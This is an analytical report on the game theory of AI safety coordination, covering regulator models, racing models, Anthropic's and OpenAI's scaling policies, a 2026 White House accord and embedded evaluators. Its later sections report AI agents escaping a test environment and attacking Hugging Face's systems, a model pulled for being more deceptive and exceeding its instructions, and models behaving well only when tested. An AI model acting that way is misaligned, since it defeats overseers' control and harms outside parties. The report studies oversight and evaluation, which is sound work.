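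Businesses report growing interest in responsible AI. In the Stanford HAI and McKinsey survey, the share without responsible AI policies fell from 24% in 2024 to 11% in 2025. But 59% cited knowledge gaps as an obstacle to putting responsible AI into practice, and 48% cited limited budgets. These answers are about companies' own practices, and writing a policy is much cheaper than choosing a more expensive supplier.

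None of these studies puts a monetary value on harm to anyone but the buyer. Suppose a safer agent prevents $30 of expected damage to the company that buys it and $60 to everyone else, and the added safety costs $50 to provide. Society would gain $40, but even a company with perfect information would pay only $30 extra, so the supplier would lose $20. Labels don't solve this problem because they only show buyers how safe a product is.

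Some buyers care about how AI affects other people. Many of those who moved from ChatGPT to Claude in early 2026 objected to military uses of AI that were unlikely to affect them. But most could switch to a free app, so their choice is not evidence of how much they would have paid.

### Users who judge the regulator

Buyers might not need to assess AI systems themselves if they could rely on a regulator. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, modelled this with three groups. Users adopt AI or go without it, developers build it safely or unsafely, and regulators enforce the rules or avoid the effort of doing so. In each group, people tend to copy whoever is doing best.

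In one of their numerical examples, safe development costs a developer 0.5, and the penalty for being caught developing unsafely is 1.5. A regulator receives 4 when a user adopts AI, and enforcement costs the regulator 0.5. In the basic version of the model, the regulator receives the 4 whether or not it enforces, so enforcing only loses it 0.5. Regulators therefore stop enforcing, and raising the penalty for developers makes no difference because nobody imposes it.

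Paying regulators a bonus for every unsafe developer they catch helps only for a while. Regulators start enforcing and developers become safe, so there is soon nobody left to catch. Without bonuses, regulators stop enforcing, and unsafe development returns.

The cycle can end if users refuse to adopt AI when its regulator has a bad reputation. A regulator that skips enforcement then saves 0.5 but loses 4 for every user who stays away. Even without bonuses, regulators do better by enforcing the rules if more than one user in eight will adopt AI under a good regulator. If every regulator enforces the rules and more than a third of users adopt, developers also do better by spending 0.5 on safety than by risking the penalty.

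User rewards can motivate regulators to enforce safety rules only if the rewards exceed the cost of enforcement. If enforcement costs 5, a regulator loses money by enforcing even when every user rewards it with 4. This could happen with advanced AI, since Alalawi and colleagues note that evaluating the largest models takes expensive computers and scarce experts. Users who insist on good regulation may then end up using less AI without being any safer.

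The model is useful because users need to know only whether a regulator does its job, which is easier than judging every product. But it assumes that accurate information about regulators is public, and that users go without AI when the regulator is bad. Real users can choose another product, perhaps from a country with laxer rules. The model also assumes that the harm from unsafe AI falls on the person who uses it. If the harm fell on others, users would have no selfish reason to care how good the regulator was.

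*Trust or Check?* (2026) models users who can monitor an AI system directly and treats trust as checking it less often. Its results suggest that making checks easier encourages developers to be trustworthy. Otherwise, companies can gradually shift more risk onto their users.

### The dispute over Anthropic

Even experts who study these companies closely disagree about what a good ranking means. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of weakening its safety pledges, lobbying for rules that serve its own interests, and using its reputation for safety to win over investors,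 employees and the public.

Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports that the signatories include safety researchers and people who want AI developed as fast as possible. Some have founded or run other AI companies. Another signatory is Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, whose index ranks Anthropic first. His signature is consistent with that ranking, because Anthropic came first of nine companies with only a C+.

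The charge about pledges is the best documented. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic removed a commitment to unilaterally pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. But the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped such pledges. The change is therefore good evidence that Anthropic is less cautious than it promised to be, but not that it is less cautious than its competitors.

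The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight. This charge is harder to assess. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already cited the company's position on SB 53, a California AI safety law, as one of several choices that came at a cost.

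The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the statement. Amodei had answered similar criticism in October. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), he said that Anthropic had held back Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding software flaws, for four months and had turned away Chinese-controlled companies.

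These decisions are better evidence than a slogan because they cost money. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of the decisions. A four-month delay is a convincing signal of caution only if a less cautious company in the same position could have refused to wait and would have done so.

Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out that the statement is also not a technical test of Anthropic's models. The signatories are mainly concerned with where the company is taking AI development. A hospital choosing an assistant needs to know which one is least likely to give a patient the wrong dose, and agreeing with the statement would not help it find out.

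## Will a developer adopt a costly safety practice if its rivals may not?

When customers cannot tell which AI system is safer, they give a developer little reward for adopting a costly safety practice. Whether the developer can afford the practice then depends largely on whether its rivals adopt it too.

The assurance game introduced earlier shows how confident a developer must be that its rival will test. Developer A gets 4 if both developers test, 0 if only A tests, 3 if only B tests and 2 if neither does. If A thinks B will test with probability *p*, A gets 4*p* on average from testing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, from skipping. Testing is better when 4*p* is more than 2 + *p*, which means *p* must be above 2/3, the threshold stated earlier.

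A penalty of 1 for skipping, such as a fine, cuts the payoffs for skipping from 3 and 2 to 2 and 1. A then tests if *p* exceeds 1/3, which is half the confidence it needed without the penalty. The penalty is still too small to force anyone to test.

The more rivals A has, the harder it is for A to be confident that they will all test. Suppose A has five rivals and testing pays off only if all of them test. A still needs a 2/3 chance that all five will. If they decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to test, because 0.92⁵ is about 2/3. If each is 90% likely, the chance that all five test is only 59%, so A skips testing. With the penalty, 81% each is enough. If A needed only four of the five to test, 77% each would be enough even without a penalty.

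Rivals don't decide independently, since each watches the others. If all five always made the same choice, A would need to be only two-thirds sure that they would adopt the practice.

### What verification adds

Verification means that outsiders check whether a party does what it has promised. One benefit is that it gives rivals evidence of whether the party is keeping its promise. Suppose developer A thinks developer B is equally likely to test or skip testing, and an auditor then approves B. If the auditor approves 95% of developers that test and 10% of those that skip, A should now be about 90% sure that B tests. If the auditor also approves half of those that skip, A should be only about 66% sure, which is slightly too low for A to adopt testing itself.

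Verification also limits how long a careful developer tests alone. Suppose a rival skips testing, outsiders catch it a tenth of the way through the contest, and A then stops testing too. A gets 0 for the first tenth of the contest and 2 for the rest, or 1.8 overall, instead of 0. The rival gets 2.1 instead of 3. A now needs to be only about 10% confident that its rival will test for testing to be the better choice.

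Early detection can even turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. In the version introduced earlier, a developer got 5 by skipping while its rival tested. If detection limits that payoff to a tenth of the time and the developer gets 2 for the rest, its total is 2.3, less than the 4 it would get if both tested. Testing is then the better choice if the developer is at least about 11% confident that its rival will test too.

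These figures assume that A suffers no lasting loss before it reacts. That assumption is optimistic for a delayed release, because customers who leave may not return. It is more realistic for a practice that a developer can switch off, such as monitoring its models for dangerous behaviour. But monitoring can use a lot of computing power while it runs. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

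### Racing to build the first powerful AI

Whether confidence would be enough depends on the kind of game the developers are playing. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models an extreme contest in which several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster.

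A disaster is worth 0 to every team and winning safely is worth 1. If a rival wins safely, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. *e* ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each chooses a safety level of

*μ* / (*ne*)

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here *n* is the number of teams and *μ* is the range over which their capabilities vary. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1/2, two teams both choose full safety. Five teams choose 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. All five would do better if everyone chose full safety, but each could then gain by cutting its own, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Reducing enmity to 0.2 would remove the problem.

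The race is more dangerous when the teams know who is ahead. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, again up to 1. With *e* = 1/2, a team that leads by 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.2, because if it were more careful, its rival could gain by taking more risk and overtaking it. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster is about 42%, compared with zero when neither team knows the capabilities.

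A developer can become more willing to follow a safety practice when outsiders verify that a rival follows it, but could become less careful if they verify that the rival has almost caught up. The model is much harsher than today's AI market, though, because in it only one developer can win and nobody can correct a mistake.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. They do not assume a particular game, but four of the conditions change a payoff in the assurance game.

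| Condition | Meaning | Change in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | Others will probably cooperate | *p* rises |
| **Shared upside** | Everyone gains more from cooperating together | The 4 rises |
| **Low exposure** | Cooperating alone costs less | The 0 rises |
| **Low advantage** | Exploiting a cooperative rival pays less | The 3 falls |
| **Shared downside** | Everyone loses more if nobody cooperates | The 2 falls |

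Changing any one of these payoffs by 1 lowers the confidence needed from 2/3 to 1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, the conditions are not interchangeable, because a developer whose rival tests still gains by skipping tests unless the shared upside grows or the advantage of skipping shrinks. More trust only makes the developer more confident that its rival will test and that it can exploit this by skipping.

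### Choosing when to release

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models the advantage of releasing first. Two firms start developing at the same time, and the longer each waits to release its model, the better and safer the model becomes. In the main numerical example, quality at time *t* is 1 − *e*^(−*t*), where *e* here is the mathematical constant 2.718. Social harm is the square of the amount by which quality falls short of 1. The first firm to release gets 70% of the market and the other gets 30%, but they share it equally if they release together. Future profits are discounted at a rate of 10%.

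A firm that plans to wait must worry that its rival will release just before it does, so it has a reason to release even sooner.

| | Release time | Quality, out of 1 | Social harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No commitments** | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| **Credible commitments to wait** | 2.40 | 0.91 | 0.008 |
| **Best for society** | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.005 |

Qi's formulas imply that each firm earns about 0.36 if both wait until 2.40. A firm that releases just before then earns 0.50, so each is tempted to release first, as in a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, a firm's promise is credible only if others can see the firm break it and can punish the firm for doing so. Otherwise both firms ignore their promises and go back to releasing at 0.38.

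Qi's conclusion that both firms release at time 0.38 is doubtful. Each would then earn 0.15, but a firm that expects its rival to release at 0.38 would earn 0.21 by waiting until 2.40, even with only 30% of the market. More plausibly, one firm rushes and the other releases later. The first release still comes much too early, so Qi's basic point holds.

The size of the problem depends a lot on the first firm's advantage. If the first firm gets 55% of the market instead of 70%, the same formulas give a first release at time 1.05, when quality is 0.65. The willingness of users and businesses to try rival assistants in 2026 suggests that 70% may be too high. But Qi's assumption that better models are safer is too optimistic for some risks. For example, a model that gets better at finding software flaws may become more dangerous the longer its developer improves it.

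### Would everyone really rather race?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues more firmly that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer can gain a decisive lead by accelerating while its rivals hold back, and must accelerate when they do or become obsolete. Dasdan believes that everyone would be better off if all held back, but that secret training and the lack of a world authority make an agreement to do so very hard to enforce.

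But part of Dasdan's argument contradicts the rest. Dasdan argues that even the likely winner should prefer restraint, because the winner will probably deploy an unsafe system and lose more than it gains. If developers believed this, they would have no reason to race when everyone else held back. They might still race against a reckless rival if they thought disaster would happen anyway, but these incentives would make the race an assurance game.

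Dasdan acknowledges that developers may discount catastrophic risks. If they do, they could be in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would expect to enjoy the profits of winning. So the dispute is partly about what the people running AI companies believe about these risks.

OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 suggests that racing is not always a developer's best choice. In August, it paused training for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and another, Astra, might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. OpenAI later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to exceed its instructions, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1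 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements slow its releases.

OpenAI went ahead with the cancellation without waiting for its rivals to promise the same. But the problems could also hurt OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, described the cancellation as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. The episode is much weaker evidence that a developer would accept a long delay mainly to protect people who are not its customers.

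### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once promised to accept such a delay whatever its rivals did. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for more capable models. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

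Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which rivals would copy its safeguards and try to improve on them. In a review of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. This is some evidence that going first can attract followers. However, publishing a framework takes little effort, and most of the burden comes later, when a model becomes dangerous enough to need the safeguards.

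Version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in October 2024, made the policy more flexible but kept the promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter protections, mainly to keep its AI from helping people make chemical and biological weapons. The company considered the costs reasonable and did not wait for an agreement with its competitors.

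In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* dropped the unilateral promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy (2026), now in version 3.4, attributes the change to a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

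Competition was one of several reasons. Anthropic had expected dangerous capabilities to be easier to recognise. By 2026, its models passed most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they could help someone make a weapon. A longer laboratory study gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished. This uncertainty made it harder to persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments were also moving slowly, and a company could not achieve some protections against the most capable state hackers alone.

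Competition was clearly important to the change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. But Qi goes too far in calling the change a direct confirmation of the release-timing model, because the model contains neither ambiguous tests nor safeguards that a company cannot build.

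In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that people had relied on the old promises and that breaking them makes future coordination harder. This is a serious problem in an assurance game, because if rivals have seen a company withdraw a promise before it became hard to keep, they have less reason to trust its next one. Mowshowitz does credit Anthropic with announcing the change in advance. A promise that Anthropic did not intend to keep could have done more damage by giving others false confidence.

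### Commitments that depend on competitors

Anthropic replaced its promise with three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or help double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Evidence required | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is ahead** | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, delaying development and deployment if necessary while its lead lasts |
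| **Competitors are careful** | Strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable frontier model, or soon to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, delaying if necessary |
| **A competitor has a better safeguard** | Strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

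These commitments do not cover the case where delaying is hardest. If Anthropic is level with a careless competitor, it is neither ahead nor facing only careful competitors, so the commitments do not require it to delay. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model also predicts the least safety when a race is close. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not commit to doing so.

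The evidence will also be hard to obtain. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies and will have to use its judgement. The commitment about careful competitors requires good evidence about all of them, so one secretive company could prevent it from taking effect. If every developer adopted that commitment and waited for proof that the others were already careful, none would be required to act.

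Mowshowitz regards Anthropic's new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. The policy could still help if Anthropic treats it as binding, since it would give competitors a reason to prove that they are careful.

### When a rival is less careful

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) announced that the company might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause allows OpenAI to do less when another developer is unsafe, unlike Anthropic's rule for careful competitors, which can require Anthropic to do more when others are safe.

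OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company lower its safeguards in response to a rival's actions only if it has first rigorously confirmed what the rival did and the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The company must also announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

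The defence for skipping a safeguard that rivals lack is that it achieves little if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. This argument makes most sense for misuse. If a rival's model already gives any criminal working instructions for a cyberattack, refusing to give them may frustrate customers without stopping many attacks.

This reasoning makes much less sense for accidents, because each unsafe system can cause its own accident. If five systems each have an independent 2% chance of escaping their developers' control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 10%. Conitzer's two versions of the self-improvement game differ in the same way. A developer may be right that a second unsafe system adds little risk, but only if it creates the same danger as the first rather than an additional one.

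Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the updated framework focused on this clause. One danger is that developers lower their safeguards together. Suppose developers rate their safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI's are at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 5. OpenAI could drop to 6 and still be more protective than the rival. If the rival's next model is at 3, OpenAI could drop to 4. Each step might add too little risk to count as meaningful, even though the total drop is large.

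Two companies that both followed the clause could not start this decline, because neither could set its standards below the other's. But a careless third company could lead both to lower their standards. Requiring them to announce each change is better than a quiet decline because critics get a chance to object, but it does not prevent a decline. OpenAI may also change the clause itself. Axios reported that by August 2026 the company was rewriting the whole framework.

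Competition can also strengthen safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that other companies almost always became more interested in that practice. This is one executive's account of his own strategy, but it is plausible that competition works this way when a practice helps recruit scarce researchers. It would do less to spread a safeguard that causes months of delay.

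### Promising to act together

Developers could make conditional commitments, which are promises to adopt a practice if specified others adopt it too. This could keep them from waiting for one another to act or lowering their standards because others do. In the two-developer assurance game, suppose A and B can each sign a promise to test if the other signs too. If both sign, both test and A gets 4. If either refuses, neither tests and A gets 2, so A never does worse by signing.

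A can therefore gain by signing but cannot lose, so it no longer needs to be two-thirds confident in B. The payoffs from signing are the same in the prisoner's dilemma, but there each developer could get 5 by signing and then secretly breaking its promise, so the promise needs verification and penalties to hold. In an assurance game, each developer wants to keep its promise once it knows that the other is doing so.

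A still has a reason not to sign, because negotiating takes time and money that would be wasted if B refused. The economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a solution in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts* (1998). An organiser promises to pay people who sign if too few others do.

Suppose a safety practice would cost each of six developers $30 million, and each would gain $50 million if all six adopted it. An organiser offers them a contract. If all six sign, each must adopt the practice and pay the organiser $5 million. If anyone refuses, the contract is void and the organiser pays each developer that signed $2 million. Each developer then faces these payoffs, in millions of dollars:

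| | All five others sign | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | 15 | 2 |
| **Refuse** | 0 | 0 |

Signing is better for a developer whatever the others do, so it does not need to trust that they will sign. If all six sign, the organiser earns $30 million and pays no bonus. The organiser would pay at most $10 million, if five sign and one refuses.

The contract works because all six developers must sign, but this also lets any one of them block it. If only five signatures were needed and the sixth developer would get the $50 million anyway, that developer would do better to refuse and let the other five pay for the practice. The contract also fails if a developer's own gain is too small. If the practice mainly protected outsiders and brought each developer only $20 million, each would lose $15 million when all six signed. Someone would then have to pay the developers to adopt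 the practice, not just compensate them if the agreement failed.

### Why the trigger must be clear

All these promises need a clear trigger, the event that brings them into force. Suppose six developers each promise to adopt "strong safeguards" if the others have comparable ones, and each judges for itself whether they do. Even if all six are honest, they may disagree about which safeguards qualify. If each has an independent 80% chance of being satisfied with the others' safeguards, the chance that all six are satisfied is 26%. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different views of what good risk assessment requires.

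A vague trigger also lets a developer that doesn't want to adopt the practice falsely claim that its rivals' safeguards are not comparable, and nobody can prove that it has broken its promise. The others therefore can't infer much from its signature about what it will do. A dominant assurance contract has the same weakness, because the organiser and the developers can disagree about whether the agreement has failed and the bonus is due.

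After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz proposed a more precise condition in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Under this proposal, Anthropic would hold back new models at its two highest levels until about the end of 2026, unless OpenAI released its next Astra or Sol upgrade or another company plausibly caught up with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Whether another company has plausibly caught up is much easier to dispute than whether OpenAI has released a model, because everyone can see a release.

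Safeguards are harder to observe than releases, so a promise to adopt them if rivals do needs a more carefully chosen condition. If the promise takes effect when "our competitors can make a strong argument that risk is contained", each developer has to judge that argument for itself. A clearer condition would be that each of five named companies gives a named auditor 30 days to test its most capable model before release. The auditor could still do a poor job, but the developers would know when their promise had taken effect.

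## Can rival developers set a safety standard together?

A developer that will not accept a costly safety practice alone may accept it as part of an agreement with its rivals. For the agreement to hold, each developer must know that the others are willing, and that the others know it is willing too. They must all agree on what counts as compliance. Outsiders must be able to check what each developer does, and a developer that cheats must lose something. The agreement must also cover any company that could win customers by ignoring it.

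The leading developers tried to agree on a shared safety standard in the second half of 2026. By early December, they had done much more to show they were willing than to decide what would happen if one of them cheated.

### Saying it in public

Two developers may not test their models even when both are willing, if they learn of each other's willingness only privately. In the assurance game, a developer tests only if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. Suppose A has learned privately that B is willing to test if it can count on A to test. A thinks there is only a 60% chance that B has learned the same about A, and B will skip testing if it hasn't. A can therefore be at most 60% sure that B will test, so A skips testing. If both had declared their willingness publicly, in front of each other, neither would have this doubt, because their willingness would be common knowledge,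 meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it, and that competition discouraged each company from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI development. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination.

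Rivals could see from the statement that many of their senior people shared the same worry. But the signatories asked only for the means to slow down, and most of them could not commit their employers to anything.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress in AI capabilities. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the company's systems. Amodei proposed three steps:

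1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its rivals. The second needs the whole industry, and the third needs other countries.

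Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX, which now owns xAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded to the proposal within hours. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman also promised to let independent evaluators into OpenAI. This was quick progress towards common knowledge, but only of a general kind. According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the three men endorsed "variations" of the proposal, so each could sincerely support a different agreement.

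### Six companies, six sets of standards

President Trump rejected a slowdown, but on 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies made four commitments but set no dates until they met administration officials on 3 December. The table combines the accord with the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

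| Commitment | Date | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| **Internal controls on models during training and use** | Plan announced by 31 December 2026; minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 | How strict the standards must be |
| **An internal team to check the controls** | 31 December 2026 | How much power the team will have |
| **An external auditor or evaluator** | Hired by 31 December 2026 | What the auditor may see and when it must finish |
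| **Oversight by an independent board committee** | Companies "aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | Whether the public will learn what it concludes |

Some failures will be easy to see because the promises have dates. On 1 January, anyone will be able to ask whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be much harder to tell whether the company is safer, because the promised minimum standards are internal, according to the White House statement quoted by CNA. Six companies could each keep their promises with a different standard. One might stop a training run whenever a model tries to break into another system, while another might only record the attempt.

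Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies did agree to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. They could draw on work by the UK AI Security Institute, which plans to help developers establish good technical practice that could later become formal standards. The institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is not trying to impose requirements.

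The accord is also weaker than what some of its signers had demanded. In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous AI (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September, he wanted governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer. The accord includes neither measure. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up some of its terms as "police yourselves".

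Trying to get every developer to sign a safety agreement tends to weaken it. Suppose standards are scored from 0 to 10 for strictness, and the strictest that each of six companies would accept are 10, 8, 7, 5, 3 and 2. An agreement that all six must sign can be no stricter than 2. Leaving out the two most reluctant companies raises the limit to 5, but those two can then gain an advantage over the others by following weaker standards.

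The best defence of the accord is that it sets a minimum that companies can exceed and brings in developers that had promised less. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, its signers also accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The danger is that a company could use the accord as proof that it has done enough, and OpenAI's choice of evaluators already gives some reason to worry about this.

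### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer but for an outside organisation. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model is not enough. A model can cause harm inside the company long before release, as the one that attacked Hugging Face did. Safety also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. A model may also behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. An evaluator who can see training records and talk to staff has some chance of finding these problems.

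Judging by the published terms, Anthropic has gone furthest towards this. In October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

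Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs permission to publish. Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture, will test models and their safeguards under a partnership still at an early stage.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November, described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task:

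| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Find out whether models might work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they speak to |
| **METR** | Look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and test its monitoring | The first assessment covers one training run |
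| **Transluce** | Judge OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks, with access only to material and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| **Goodfire** | Study what happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme breaks Altman's promise of employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found it much more restrictive than he had promised. However, Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord, and notes that OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's pledge when announcing it. OpenAI could therefore judge its programme in November by the weaker joint promise, although it had promised more in September.

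Time limits what evaluators can find even when they have good access. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo had four months, which is a clear improvement.

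An evaluator's right to report the limits of its evaluation may matter almost as much as its access. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect its intellectual property, and Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement. A rival developer that reads about many refusals, which it would not otherwise know about, can lower its confidence in OpenAI.

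Both companies chose their own evaluators, so the evaluators are not fully independent and have the same reason to be lenient as auditors paid by the seller. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, in The American Conservative, makes the more specific accusation that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. That would be a reason for another body to choose evaluators, but it does not show that METR has been lenient.

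The same article claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least that much in evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges there that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation, what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

The other four signers have until 31 December to hire an auditor, but the accord does not require them to give that auditor the kind of access METR has at Anthropic.

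### What a broken promise would cost

Verification deters cheating only if developers who are caught face a penalty. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, the regulator always caught the offender, so a fine above 1 was enough to remove the temptation to skip the tests while a rival ran them. If evaluators caught a developer only half the time, the penalty would have to be above 2, and if they caught it one time in five, above 5. Restricting what evaluators can see therefore requires a larger penalty.

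The accord's only penalty is damage to a company's reputation. On this basis, Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticises Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks. Bankers take supervisors seriously because the government can punish the bank. METR can publish an alarming report about Anthropic, but it cannot make Anthropic stop training a model.

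A bad report could still damage a company's reputation, drive away researchers and customers, or strengthen a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But this harm is unpredictable, and it would probably be smallest for a company that had little reputation for safety to begin with.

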